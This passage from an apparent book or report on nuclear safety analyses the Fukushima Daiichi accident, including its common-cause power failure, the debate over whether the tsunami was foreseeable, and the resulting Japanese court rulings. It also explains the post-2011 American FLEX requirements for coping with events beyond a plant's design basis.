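The shaking cut the plant off from the grid. Seven power lines ran to the plant, but six came from the same substation and several shared pylons. Damaged switches and electrical arcs disconnected most of the lines, and a pylon on the site collapsed, bringing down both lines that served Units 5 and 6. Of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators, one was out of service for inspection and the other 12 started. Up to this point, the plant was responding as designed.

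The first tsunami wave, 4 to 5 metres high, arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake. The seawalls, which TEPCO had built for 5.5 metres, kept it out. The second wave came about 10 minutes later. The IAEA puts its run-up, the height it reached at its furthest point inland, at 14 to 15 metres. The earthquake had lowered the ground by about 0.7 metres, so water stood 5 or 6 metres deep in places around Units 1 to 4.

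Water disabled the seawater pumps and poured into the buildings. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current. Over the next 10 to 15 minutes, Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost the direct current from their batteries, and with it most of their instruments and controls. The control room for Units 1 and 2 went dark. TEPCO had procedures for a station blackout but none for also losing the batteries, which were supposed to last eight hours.

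The three reactors that had been running then lost their cooling at different times:

| | How the core was cooled after the flood | When that cooling stopped | When fire engines first got water in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | It was not | About the time of the flood | 04:00 on 12 March |
| Unit 2 | A pump driven by the reactor's steam | About 13:00 on 14 March | About 20:00 on 14 March |
| Unit 3 | Two steam-driven pumps, one after the other | Early on 13 March | 09:25 on 13 March |

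Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that needs no pump. Steam from the reactor flows through tubes in a tank of cold water, condenses, and runs back down to the core. Operators had been switching it on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and it was off when the flood came. Later that evening some indicator lights came back, and the operators opened the valves they could control, but the condenser did not work. Other valves, inside the containment, had apparently closed by themselves.

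These valves close if a pipe breaks, to stop coolant escaping. The circuits that detect a break need battery power, so the designers made the valves close if the circuits lost power. This was a cautious choice for a pipe break, which was a design-basis accident, but in an accident outside the design basis it shut off the reactor's only cooling.

Unit 2 fared better because its steam-driven pump ran for almost three days without battery power to control it. The designers had intended it to run for at least four hours. For the first 11 hours, nobody knew it was working. The site's managers feared that Unit 2's fuel would be uncovered by 21:40 on the first evening, but Unit 1 was in much greater danger.

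In Unit 3 the batteries had survived, and the operators switched off nonessential equipment to make them last. The first steam-driven pump stopped after 20 hours, and an emergency cooling pump took over for another 14. The operators worried that this second pump would break and release radioactive steam, so they turned it off, planning to use a fire pump that worked only at low pressure. But the valves that should have kept the pressure down would not open, and the pressure soon rose too high for the fire pump. Workers eventually opened the valves with batteries taken from cars.

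Overheated cladding reacted with steam in all three reactors and produced hydrogen. Nitrogen inside the containments kept the hydrogen from burning there, but the hydrogen leaked into the surrounding reactor buildings, which were full of air. Unit 1's building exploded at 15:36 on 12 March, almost a day after the flood. Workers had just connected a temporary power supply and hoses for seawater, and the explosion damaged both before anyone could use them. Unit 3's building exploded at 11:01 on 14 March, damaging hoses and fire engines and closing a valve that operators needed to vent Unit 2. Unit 4's building exploded the next morning, although its reactor contained no fuel. The hydrogen had probably come from Unit 3 through shared ventilation pipes. Unit 2's building did not explode, but the unit's containment failed that morning.

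All three cores melted. The government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. Workers restored grid power to Units 1 and 2 after nine days, and to Units 3 and 4 after two weeks. Assessments that treated each reactor separately would have missed much of this, because explosions at one unit repeatedly undid work at another.

### Why the backup power failed together

Each unit had at least two generators, so the plant satisfied the single-failure criterion. But a generator is useful only if its engine stays cool and its switchgear, the equipment that directs its power to the pumps, stays dry. The flood attacked several of these links at once:

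| Generators | Engine cooling | Engine location | Switchgear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at Units 1 to 5 | Seawater | Basements | Wet | Lost |
| One each at Units 2 and 4 | Air | Ground floor of a shared building | Wet, in the basement below | Engines undamaged, but no way to deliver power |
| Two at Unit 6 | Seawater | Basement | Dry | Lost when their cooling pumps failed |
| One at Unit 6 | Air | Ground floor of a separate building | Dry | Kept running |

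The surviving generator, at Unit 6, was air-cooled, but so were the two that failed at Units 2 and 4, so air cooling was necessary but not enough. The Unit 6 generator also stood on ground three metres higher, and its switchgear, in the reactor building, stayed dry. One of Unit 6's water-cooled generators ran again on 19 March, after workers restored power to its cooling system, which suggests that the engine was sound and only its cooling had failed.

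TEPCO had added the three air-cooled generators in the 1990s to improve the plant's ability to deal with severe accidents. It chose air cooling because the existing seawater system had no capacity left, so the benefit of having generators that did not depend on seawater was partly accidental. TEPCO lost that benefit at Units 2 and 4 by putting the switchgear in a basement.

The surviving generator allowed workers to cool the reactors in Units 5 and 6. They used an existing cable between the two units to power the pumps and valves that Unit 5 needed, and both units reached a stable, cool state on 20 March. Similar cables linked Units 1 and 2, and Units 3 and 4, but neither pair had a working generator.

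The batteries at Units 1, 2 and 4 were in the basement and, like the switchgear, failed because they flooded. Unit 3's batteries were on a level between the basement and the ground floor and stayed dry. Its operators therefore had working instruments for more than a day, though this did not prevent core damage.

The IAEA concludes that the emergency generators formally complied with its safety requirements, but that nobody had properly evaluated the chance of a common-cause failure. As at Browns Ferry, the electrical diagrams did not show the weakness, which was visible only on a drawing that showed each item's elevation.

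### The cliff edge

Judging by where the equipment stood, the consequences of a tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi would have risen in steps:

- *Up to about 6 metres*, the raised pump motors should have kept working, and the plant would have had little trouble.
- *Between about 6 and 10 metres*, the plant would have lost its seawater pumps and therefore its water-cooled generators. This would have been a serious accident. But the batteries and switchgear would have stayed dry, and each pair of units would still have had an air-cooled generator.
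- *Above 10 metres*, water could enter the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 and disable almost everything in a few minutes.

An increase in wave height from 9 to 11 metres mattered much more than an increase from 7 to 9 metres, which is known as a cliff-edge effect. The earthquake had also lowered the threshold, because the ground had sunk to about 9.3 metres by the time the water arrived.

The shaking also exceeded the plant's design values, but the IAEA found no sign that it had damaged the main safety equipment. At Unit 5 the strongest horizontal acceleration was 0.56 g (*g* is the acceleration due to gravity), more than twice the original design value of 0.26 g and about a fifth above the value TEPCO had adopted in 2008. Japanese designers had to calculate a building's strength in several ways and use the most demanding result, which gave the structures a good deal of spare strength. Steel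 and reinforced concrete also tend to bend and crack before they collapse, whereas an electrical panel stops working when it is submerged in seawater.

A Japanese parliamentary inquiry said the shaking might have broken a pipe or disabled the generators in Unit 1 before the water arrived. The IAEA rejects this, citing TEPCO's records showing that the generators stopped immediately after the seawater pumps.

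The tsunami exceeded its design level by more than the shaking did, so comparing the two is not quite fair. The tsunami was over four times the licensed height and more than twice the 2009 estimate. A plant that had to withstand twice its latest estimate of shaking might have suffered badly too. Even so, the way each hazard causes damage matters when choosing a margin. European utilities check new plants against shaking 1.4 times as strong as the design earthquake. The same factor applied to the 2009 tsunami estimate would have meant checking the plant against a height of 8.5 metres, and the main buildings would have passed.

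A percentage margin added to the design flood height can end just below a cliff edge, the point at which slightly higher water would cut off the plant's power supply. An engineer can instead find that height first, then ask how confident anyone can be that the sea will never reach it. At Fukushima Daiichi, finding the height required only measuring elevations and listing the equipment in the basements.

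### Onagawa and Tokai Daini

The same tsunami struck the Onagawa, Tokai Daini and Fukushima Daini nuclear plants, and none of them suffered a meltdown. Onagawa is about 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi, and Tokai Daini is to the south. Fukushima Daini, also a TEPCO plant, is 10 kilometres away.

| Plant | Main ground level | Last estimate before 2011 | Tsunami in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
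| Fukushima Daiichi, Units 1 to 4 | 10 m | 6.1 m | 13.1 m |
| Fukushima Daini | 12 m | 5.0 m | 9.1 m (up to 14.5 m on the site) |
| Onagawa | 14.8 m | 13.6 m | 13.8 m |
| Tokai Daini | 8.9 m | 5.7 m | 5.4 m |

(Tokai Daini's heights use different local reference levels, so they are only roughly comparable.)

Onagawa is the most instructive case, because the tsunami there was slightly higher than at Fukushima Daiichi. The plant also had some of the strongest shaking of any plant, which the Taipei Times (2012) reported was beyond its design capacity. Water flooded the basement of one reactor building, but the plant kept its cooling. An IAEA team that inspected the plant in 2012 found its structures "remarkably undamaged".

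The 1970 permit for Onagawa's first reactor put the tsunami height at only 2 to 3 metres, based on a survey of historical literature. This was slightly lower than Fukushima Daiichi's 3.1 metres. But Onagawa's owner, Tohoku Electric Power, built the reactor on ground 14.8 metres high, much higher than the official calculation required, and this kept the main buildings above the wave.

TEPCO's engineers did not have the same reasons for caution as the engineers at Onagawa. Onagawa lies on a coast with a long record of high tsunamis, where narrow, V-shaped bays make the waves higher, while Fukushima Daiichi lies on a straight coast with no such record. The comparison shows that a nuclear plant could survive a wave of that height if it stood high enough, but it does not show that the height was as easy to foresee at Fukushima Daiichi.

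A modest revision to the tsunami estimate helped protect the Tokai Daini plant. Its owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, had estimated a tsunami of 4.9 metres in 2002. In 2007 the local government published a new scenario for disaster planning, and the company raised its estimate to 5.7 metres and built a higher wall around its seawater pumps. The wave that arrived was 5.4 metres, between the two estimates. Water still reached one of the pumps that cooled the emergency generators, but two of the three generators kept running. TEPCO had used the same scenario for Fukushima Daiichi and got 4.7 metres, less than its existing estimate, so it made no changes.

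The wave at Tokai Daini was less than half as high as the one at Fukushima Daiichi, so the plant's survival is little evidence of how it would have fared further north. Wave heights also differed greatly between Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini, which are only about 10 kilometres apart. TEPCO's later studies found that waves from different parts of the fault arrived almost together and reinforced one another at Fukushima Daiichi, but not at Fukushima Daini. Onagawa and Fukushima Daini also each kept a connection to the grid, which made their operators' work easier.

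Onagawa also had little margin, as the tsunami was about 20 centimetres higher than the plant owner's latest estimate and came within a metre of the level of the main site.

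## Whether the tsunami was foreseeable

TEPCO received a calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi almost three years before the accident, when the plant's licence still assumed 3.1 metres. Judges, engineers and official inquiries have since disagreed about how the company and its regulator should have responded.

A hazard can be missing from a plant's design basis for four reasons:

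- *Unimagined*: nobody thought of it.
- *Dismissed*: experts thought of it and judged it too unlikely to design for.
- *Unconfirmed*: somebody estimated it, and the people responsible were waiting for better evidence.
- *Neglected*: the people responsible accepted that it was real and did not act.

### The evidence by date

In 869 a large tsunami, known as the Jogan tsunami, flooded the coast of north-eastern Japan. In the decade or so before the accident, Japanese researchers found layers of sediment around Miyagi, north of the plant, apparently left by this tsunami and earlier ones. Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, report that the researchers concluded massive tsunamis had struck the region about once every thousand years. The researchers attributed the one in 869 to a magnitude 8.3 earthquake.

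A tsunami that occurs once in a thousand years is ten times as frequent as the rarest events that owners should protect against under IAEA guidance. But sediment on one stretch of coast doesn't show how high the water would rise at a plant further south. When TEPCO simulated an earthquake like that of 869, the wave reached about 9 metres at the site, just below the ground level of the main buildings.

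The 15.7-metre figure came from a different line of research, which the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022) describes. After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, the government set up an Earthquake Research Committee to turn research into advice for disaster planners. In July 2002 the committee concluded that a "tsunami earthquake" could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the part opposite the plant. In a tsunami earthquake the fault slips unusually slowly, so people feel little shaking but the wave is large. The committee used the 1896 Meiji Sanriku earthquake, which struck further north, as its model, and put the chance of another such earthquake somewhere along the trench at about 20 percent in 30 years.

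The committee had counted three such earthquakes in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, an average of one every 133 years. Each would break about 200 kilometres of a zone about 800 kilometres long, so any particular stretch would have one about every 530 years. None of the three had struck off Fukushima, but this is weak evidence of safety, because a stretch that averages one every 530 years has a 47 percent chance of having none in 400 years.

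The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then the regulator, asked TEPCO about the assessment within weeks. TEPCO replied in early August 2002 that there was no historical record of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. NISA told the company to find out the committee's reasons. TEPCO asked one member of the panel that had worked on the assessment. That member had objected to the conclusion but confirmed that the panel had reached it. TEPCO then told NISA that it would handle the matter through probability calculations, and NISA accepted this.

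NISA staff later heard about floods at foreign plants, and about the effects a tsunami would have at Fukushima Daiichi, in meetings with a technical support organisation. In September 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote Japan's review guidelines, told owners to allow for tsunamis that were extremely rare but could still occur during a plant's life. NISA then instructed owners to check their existing plants against the new guideline. Four and a half years later, TEPCO had still not submitted its final report on Fukushima Daiichi.

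For this check, TEPCO asked an affiliated company to calculate what the 2002 assessment implied for the site. The analysts applied the standard method to a model of the 1896 fault, moved to the trench off Fukushima. Around April 2008 they reported a maximum height of 15.707 metres, at the southeast of the site. The water would stay below the 10-metre ground level on the east side but stand 2 to 2.6 metres deep near Unit 4. Later accounts often get the source of this figure wrong. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) credits it to the 2002 assessment, which predicted an earthquake but gave no wave height for the plant. Acton and Hibbs tie TEPCO's 2008 simulations to a repeat of the 869 earthquake.

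TEPCO considered defences against a wave of this size, then stopped and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment. The society's standard method, which assumed no earthquake source off Fukushima, came from a panel that included power company researchers. TEPCO told NISA about the 2008 simulations on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

### Whether the 2002 assessment was too uncertain to act on

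TEPCO's defenders have a respectable case, because there was no official consensus in 2008 about the risk of large earthquakes off Fukushima. In 2003 the Earthquake Research Committee had graded the reliability of this part of its own assessment C, or "slightly low", for both location and probability. Some seismologists disputed its reading of the 1611 and 1677 earthquakes. Others thought the seabed off Fukushima differed in important ways from the seabed further north. In 2006 an expert committee of the government's Central Disaster Management Council left earthquakes off Fukushima out of its planning because nobody had confirmed that large ones recurred there.

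Mamoru Miura, the only judge who dissented in the 2022 Supreme Court case, answered most of these points. He argued that the grade of C reflected a shortage of data, not evidence that the committee was wrong, and that the disaster council's decision about which areas should have a legal duty to draw up plans was partly a question of policy. He also noted that a tsunami earthquake off Nicaragua in 1992 had occurred in a trench without the seabed feature that some critics thought necessary. Finally, he argued that the law required protection against even extremely rare disasters, so a regulator could not wait for seismologists to agree.

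Some rough arithmetic supports Miura. Suppose an engineer in 2008 gave the assessment one chance in ten of being right about Fukushima, and thought that half of such earthquakes would send water over the 10-metre ground. The yearly chance of a flood would be 1/530 × 1/10 × 1/2, or about 1 in 10,600. Miura cites the IAEA's objective for existing reactors of no more than about one severely damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. If every such flood melted a core, this hazard alone would nearly reach that limit. An engineer who gave the assessment one chance in a hundred would get 1 in 106,000 and might reasonably give other hazards priority. The grade of C makes one in a hundred look too low, but calculation can't determine the right probability.

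### The inquiries and international practice

The Japanese parliament's inquiry, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, reported in July 2012 that the accident was a "profoundly manmade disaster" that TEPCO and the authorities should have foreseen and prevented. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. It found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power.

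The government's own inquiry, under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, aimed to learn lessons rather than assign responsibility. It put more weight on a shared belief that severe accidents did not happen in Japan, which kept both the company and the regulator from preparing for one. According to Acton and Hibbs, its interim report also criticised the operators of Units 1 and 3 for delays in emergency cooling. Acton and Hibbs consider the criticism unfair because the operators had lost their instruments and were working in the dark.

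Acton and Hibbs compared Japanese practice with practice abroad and found that TEPCO and NISA had paid too little attention to past tsunamis, even though one catalogue listed twelve since 1498 that reached more than 10 metres in and around Japan. TEPCO's simulations did not include the detailed layout of the plant, and the Japanese method covered the height of the water but not its force or the debris it carried. In February 2011 NISA allowed Unit 1 to run for ten more years after a review that focused on ageing equipment and did not reassess the tsunami hazard.

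They are careful about hindsight, and write only that better practice "might" have predicted the disaster. Japanese seismologists had given a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi a 99 percent chance within thirty years, but the actual earthquake was magnitude 9.0. The other half of their argument depends less on prediction. After a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France in 1999, European owners strengthened their defences against extreme events, and Japanese operators knew about this. TEPCO could have put generators and batteries on higher ground or in watertight rooms without first deciding how large the next tsunami would be.

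### The court rulings

Japanese courts have ruled on different questions, which explains some of the apparent contradictions between their decisions.

| Ruling | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | Would government action have prevented the accident? | Not shown, so the state is not liable |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Did four former TEPCO executives fail in their duty to the company? | Yes; they owe it 13.32 trillion yen |
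| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Were two of them criminally negligent? | No |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Did the four executives fail in their duty to the company? | No; they owe nothing |

In the case against the state, the Sendai High Court had found that by the end of 2002 the minister in charge could have foreseen a tsunami above the site level. Lower courts in other cases had disagreed about how reliable the assessment was, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). The Supreme Court's majority did not address that question and considered only whether an order to TEPCO would have prevented the accident.

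The majority reasoned that TEPCO would have answered an order by building a seawall, since that was how Japanese plants dealt with tsunamis. It would have designed the wall for the 2008 estimate and concentrated on the southeast side. The real tsunami also came over the east side, and the water around the buildings was up to 5.5 metres deep, compared with an estimated 2.6 metres. The judges concluded that a large amount of water would probably have got in even with the wall. Hiroyuki Kanno agreed with the result but wrote that both TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow" to examine the assessment.

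Another judge in the majority, Koichi Kusano, asked what would have happened if the earthquake had been only as large as the committee predicted. He thought the plant would probably have survived even without new defences. Shaking would have been weak, so the grid connection would have held, and most of the switchgear at Units 1 and 2 would have stayed dry. Unit 3 would have been safe partly because construction work meant it was taking its grid power through Unit 2 that day, and Unit 4 partly because its fuel happened to be out of the reactor. Kusano was "filled with horror" at how much depended on chance, but held that it still counted against the plaintiffs.

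Miura thought TEPCO would have had to do more than build a seawall, because that takes years and the plant would have been running with a known danger of flooding in the meantime. TEPCO could have sealed doors and openings around the emergency power equipment much sooner. The majority answered that hardly anyone had proposed this before the accident. Miura replied that outside experts had no reason to discuss a flood at the site, because TEPCO had not published the estimate.

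The civil case against the executives depended on whether the tsunami was foreseeable. Fortune (2022) reports that 48 shareholders brought the case and won an award of about $97 billion. The money would have gone to TEPCO. *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (Yamaguchi, 2022) reports that the District Court found the executives had known the risk and could have prevented the disaster by taking the scientific data more seriously. The court considered the 2002 assessment reliable enough to oblige them to act.

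The High Court disagreed in 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that the assessment did not give the company enough reason to start building defences quickly. The judges held that the predictions were not "pressing data", in the words of MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal.

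The criminal case concerned 44 deaths, mostly of sick and elderly people during the evacuation. World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* reports that the Tokyo District Court acquitted the three in 2019. One of them, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in 2024, and the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final in March 2025. According to Newsday, the Supreme Court found that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size. Japan Press Weekly, a Communist Party publication, reports that the judges doubted the credibility of the 2002 assessment and concluded that the executives could not have foreseen water above 10 metres.

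Courts have since followed the 2022 ruling on the state. In August 2026, 176 evacuees dropped their claims against the government and settled with TEPCO, which apologised, as nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) reports. In September the Osaka District Court cleared the state, finding that regulation could hardly have prevented the accident, according to 张's *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026). The court ordered TEPCO to pay some of the 221 plaintiffs a total of about 90 million yen, out of the 2.9 billion sought. In October the Sendai High Court also ordered TEPCO to pay in another case, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). Japanese law makes the owner of a nuclear plant compensate victims whether or not it was at fault, so an award against TEPCO does not in itself mean that the tsunami was foreseeable.

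### What a prudent regulator could have done

A regulator can act on much weaker evidence than a court needs to convict someone or award damages. NISA could have asked what the 2002 assessment would mean for the plant without first deciding whether the assessment was right. The assessment and the method for calculating wave heights both existed by July 2002, and TEPCO's affiliate needed only these to calculate a height of 15.7 metres. As Miura argued, NISA could have had that figure within about a year, but it received it only four days before the accident.

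It is less clear that acting on the figure would have saved the reactors. Watertight doors designed for 2.6 metres of water might have failed in 5.5 metres, because still water at the greater depth pushes about three and a half times as hard on a three-metre-high door. But Miura expected engineers to add a margin, and noted that even the unprotected buildings had kept some of the water out. According to the Taipei Times, the shareholders argued for putting an emergency power source on higher ground, which would have worked at either depth if its cables and switchgear had also been safe. TEPCO had the estimate for less than three years, which was probably too short to build a large seawall but long enough for smaller measures.

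TEPCO also had a reason to hope that the estimate was wrong. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* points out that when the company was considering the tsunami in 2008, another power plant was out of service because of an earthquake. This is a good reason for someone other than the company to decide how long the plant could keep running while the engineers studied the question, though it does not show that the company referred the question to them in bad faith.

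### Four diagnoses and their remedies

The earthquake was largely unforeseen. It broke an area about 450 kilometres long and 200 wide, while the committee had expected a fault 200 kilometres long and 50 wide. But the plant's owner did not need to foresee a magnitude 9 earthquake to protect the basements. It needed only to consider water above 10 metres, and by 2008 it had a calculation showing water above that height. If the failure to imagine such an earthquake was the main failure, regulators need to imagine more, perhaps with help from geologists and historians who do not work on reactors. Acton and Hibbs say that Japan's nuclear officials were unwilling to take advice from outside their field.

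The engineering society dismissed the hazard in 2002 when it assumed no tsunami source off Fukushima, and the disaster council did much the same in 2006. A lower exclusion threshold, which would require owners to design for rarer events, would have made little difference because people disagreed about which estimate of the hazard to believe. TEPCO's trial calculation in 2006 had put the probability of a wave above 10 metres at no more than 1 in 100,000 per year, while the separate 2002 assessment implied a large tsunami earthquake off Fukushima about once in 530 years. If the assessment was right, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year was already strict enough to require action, and if TEPCO's figure was right, even a limit of 1 in 100,000 would not have required it.

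The tsunami estimate is best described as unconfirmed from 2008 to 2011. TEPCO said it was not convinced that the simulations were reliable, and it referred the question to the engineers without protecting the plant in the meantime. The remedy would be to require owners to act on provisional evidence. An owner would have to report such an estimate at once, take cheap precautions while experts studied it, and accept a date by which the regulator would decide with whatever evidence it had. Owners would sometimes spend money on hazards that later research ruled out. That expense would be tolerable for sealing doors or moving switchgear, but much higher for shutting down a plant.

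The record only partly supports the view of the shareholders and the District Court that the executives neglected a danger they knew about, and the courts that ruled in 2025 did not accept it. By about 2006 TEPCO and NISA knew what a flood would do to the plant, but there is no good evidence that they believed one was likely. A more independent regulator would have helped most in August 2002, when NISA accepted TEPCO's explanation without examining the science for itself. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and Japan replaced it in 2012 with a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority. But independence would not have given NISA's staff a standard for how much evidence was enough. Under the 2006 guideline, owners were to allow for any tsunami that they could "appropriately" postulate, but there were no criteria in it for deciding which ones those were.

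## Coping equipment that does not depend on naming the cause

A year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for floods and earthquakes beyond the design basis, without first deciding how large these might be. Owners had to assume that an event had cut off all alternating current and the normal supply of cooling water, then plan how to keep the fuel cool. The assumed damage was the same whether a tsunami, a tornado or an ice storm had caused it, so the NRC could act without settling the kind of dispute that had held up TEPCO and its regulator.

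### The fire and explosion requirement of 2002

The NRC had already taken this approach to terrorism. In February 2002, five months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered owners to work out how to cool the core and used fuel, and protect the containment, if an explosion or fire destroyed a large area of the plant. Nobody could list every place an aircraft might hit, so owners planned for the damage. Engineers call this requirement B.5.b, after the paragraph of the order that contained it.

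The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012) explains why B.5.b was not enough after Fukushima. The B.5.b plans dealt with a local event that damaged parts of one reactor, but the tsunami disabled several safety functions at several reactors at once. Owners also did not have to protect the B.5.b equipment against extreme natural hazards, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* (2016). A flood could have destroyed the portable pumps along with the installed ones.

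Some owners had not maintained the equipment either. When NRC inspectors checked it in the spring of 2011, they found pumps that would not run and items that staff had taken for other jobs. At some plants, later modifications had made the plans unworkable.

### The damage owners must assume

On 12 March 2012, the NRC issued order EA-12-049, which required owners to plan for a plant that had lost all alternating current and "normal access to the ultimate heat sink", the sea, river or lake that carries away its heat. In this scenario, the plant's own pumps and intakes no longer deliver the water, but a crew can still draw it with a different pump.

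The 1988 blackout rule had required plants to cope for a fixed time, usually four or eight hours. In July 2011 the NRC's task force on Fukushima recommended a minimum of eight hours for every plant, then 72 hours with extra equipment, with outside help arranged in advance. The order went further, requiring owners to be able to keep the core, the containment and the used fuel safe indefinitely, at every reactor on the site at once, including any shut down for refuelling.

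A petition about solar storms shows the advantage of leaving the cause open. In 2011 Thomas Popik asked the NRC to make plants protect their fuel pools against storms on the sun, which can disable a power grid for a long time. The NRC (2019) concluded that the new requirements dealt with part of this problem, because they covered a long loss of power from any cause. (They did not deal with all of it. A solar storm could black out many plants together, and those plants would then compete for the same outside help.)

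Portable equipment can reduce risk substantially, as the invented plant used earlier to explain risk assessment shows. Its true core damage frequency was 107 in a million per year, of which 100 came from a flood that the risk assessment omitted because the analyst had never thought of it. If portable equipment prevents core damage nine times in ten, the total falls to about 11 in a million, and most of that reduction comes from the flood.

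Regulators still had to choose the damage, and they argued about the batteries. Fukushima's Units 1, 2 and 4 lost theirs within minutes of the flood, but the American guidance lets owners assume that batteries survive. Two NRC staff members formally objected that owners should plan to lose all electrical power, including batteries. McCree (2016), in *Draft Final Rule*, told the Commission that the staff saw no substantial safety improvement in adding this assumption. (Victor McCree was then the NRC's executive director for operations.)

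The guidance instead includes a fallback for plants that lose their batteries. Staff run a steam-driven pump by hand and read instruments with portable meters, connected at points that bypass damaged electrical equipment. Fukushima provides evidence for and against relying on this fallback. Unit 2's steam-driven pump ran for almost three days without battery power, so the fallback is realistic. But in Unit 1, valves inside the containment apparently closed when their control circuits lost power, and nobody could get in to open them.

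### FLEX in three phases

The industry proposed its own solution in December 2011, before the order, and called it FLEX. The details are in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2016), and the NRC accepts a later revision of this guide, with clarifications, as a way to comply. The order divides the response into three phases:

1. *Installed equipment.* The crew uses whatever still works, such as batteries and a steam-driven pump.
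2. *Portable equipment on the site.* The crew connects pumps and generators from a store, with enough fuel and other supplies to last until help arrives.
3. *Equipment from elsewhere.* Two national centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, hold larger pumps and generators for the whole industry and plan to deliver them within about 24 hours.

A site needs one set of portable equipment for each reactor plus a spare, which the industry calls N+1. Suppose each pump has a 5 percent chance of being broken or under repair when the crew needs it. A site with two reactors and two pumps would be short of a pump about 10 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²). With a third pump, the figure drops to about 0.7 percent. But the spare doesn't help if all three pumps are stored in one building and a tornado destroys it.

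Owners have to decide where to store the equipment as well as how many sets to keep. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they might keep one set inside the plant and another elsewhere within the site boundary. Plants also have alternative connection points for hoses and cables, so that a blocked doorway or a flooded room does not stop the work. These points have to be usable after an earthquake, flood or tornado, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

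Coping equipment needs repairs even though it may go unused for decades. Plants commonly allow themselves up to 90 days to return an unavailable item to service, provided the site still has a full set for every reactor. If that remaining set is not protected against the site's hazards, the limit is 45 days. These limits are longer than those for an installed emergency generator, which a plant can usually do without for only days or weeks before it has to shut down.

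The staff on duty have to do the early work themselves, because an event that cuts off a plant's power may also block the roads. Planners assume that nobody else can reach the site for the first six hours. At a site with several reactors, enough staff must be on duty to carry out the plan at all of them at once.

The newest American reactors, Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, need less of this equipment because they can cool the core, containment and fuel pool for 72 hours without alternating current or water from outside. Further equipment at the plant can extend this to seven days. The NRC required their owner to plan only for the final phase.

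### A worked timeline

Battery capacity usually sets the first time limit. NRC staff found that some sites had only two hours of battery capacity for the necessary equipment, while others had up to eight. Crews can extend this time by switching off nonessential equipment, but the staff thought that even then small batteries were unlikely to last much longer than four hours.

A hypothetical pressurised water reactor has a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts. Its batteries last eight hours if the crew switches off nonessential equipment early, and its protected tank holds 400 tonnes of water.

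| Hours after the power fails | What the crew does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checks that the steam-driven pump has started sending water from the tank to the steam generators | Immediate |
| 1 | Decides that power will not return soon and starts switching off nonessential equipment | Hour 2, or the batteries will not last eight hours |
| 6 | Connects a portable generator to the battery chargers | Hour 8, when the batteries run out |
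| 8 | Connects a portable pump that draws from the river | About hour 10, when the tank runs dry |
| 24 | Receives the first equipment from a national centre | When the site's own fuel runs out |

Decay heat boils off roughly 200 tonnes of water in the first four hours and about 35 tonnes an hour after that, so the tank's remaining 200 tonnes last nearly six more hours.

The plan has two hours to spare at each main connection. If fallen trees delay the generator by three hours, the crew loses its instruments for an hour and may have to run the steam-driven pump by hand. If the batteries last only four hours, the same plan fails even when everyone is on time. NRC staff expected that owners of plants with small batteries would need to put more people on shift, connect the generator sooner, or add batteries.

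An owner can also miss a deadline because a calculation was wrong. In a pressurised water reactor, some water escapes through the seals of the main coolant pumps when the seals lose cooling. Some plans assumed that each pump would leak about one gallon (four litres) a minute. For a reactor with four pumps, this is less than a tonne an hour, but tests of one seal design raised doubts about whether it would keep the leak that low. At twenty times the assumed rate, the reactor would lose about 18 tonnes an hour, and the crew would have to start replacing the water much earlier. By 2016 manufacturers were developing improved seals.

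### Fuel pools, hydrogen and vents

A second order of March 2012, EA-12-051, required instruments that let the crew read the water level in each used-fuel pool from a distance. The crew must be able to tell from the readings whether there is enough water to cool the fuel, to shield a person standing beside the pool from radiation, and to keep the fuel covered.

A spent fuel pool usually gives the crew far more time than a reactor. Suppose a pool contains 1,500 tonnes of water at 40°C and its fuel gives off 5 megawatts of heat. The water takes about 21 hours to reach boiling point and then boils away at about 8 tonnes an hour. If the pool has an area of 100 square metres and there are 7 metres of water above the fuel, the top of the fuel stays covered for about another three and a half days. A crew that can monitor the water level can safely attend to the reactors first.

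After Unit 4's building exploded at Fukushima, officials in Japan and the United States feared that its spent fuel pool had lost its water. Nobody could see the water level, so they spent effort on this danger even though the fuel had stayed covered. A reliable level gauge would have let them concentrate on the three damaged reactors.

The NRC also required better vents at boiling water reactors with Mark I and Mark II containments, the older and smaller types. When the core overheats, steam can raise the pressure in the containment until it fails. Operators can prevent this by releasing some of the gas, but at Fukushima they struggled to open the vent valves without power, and radiation made it dangerous to open some of them by hand.

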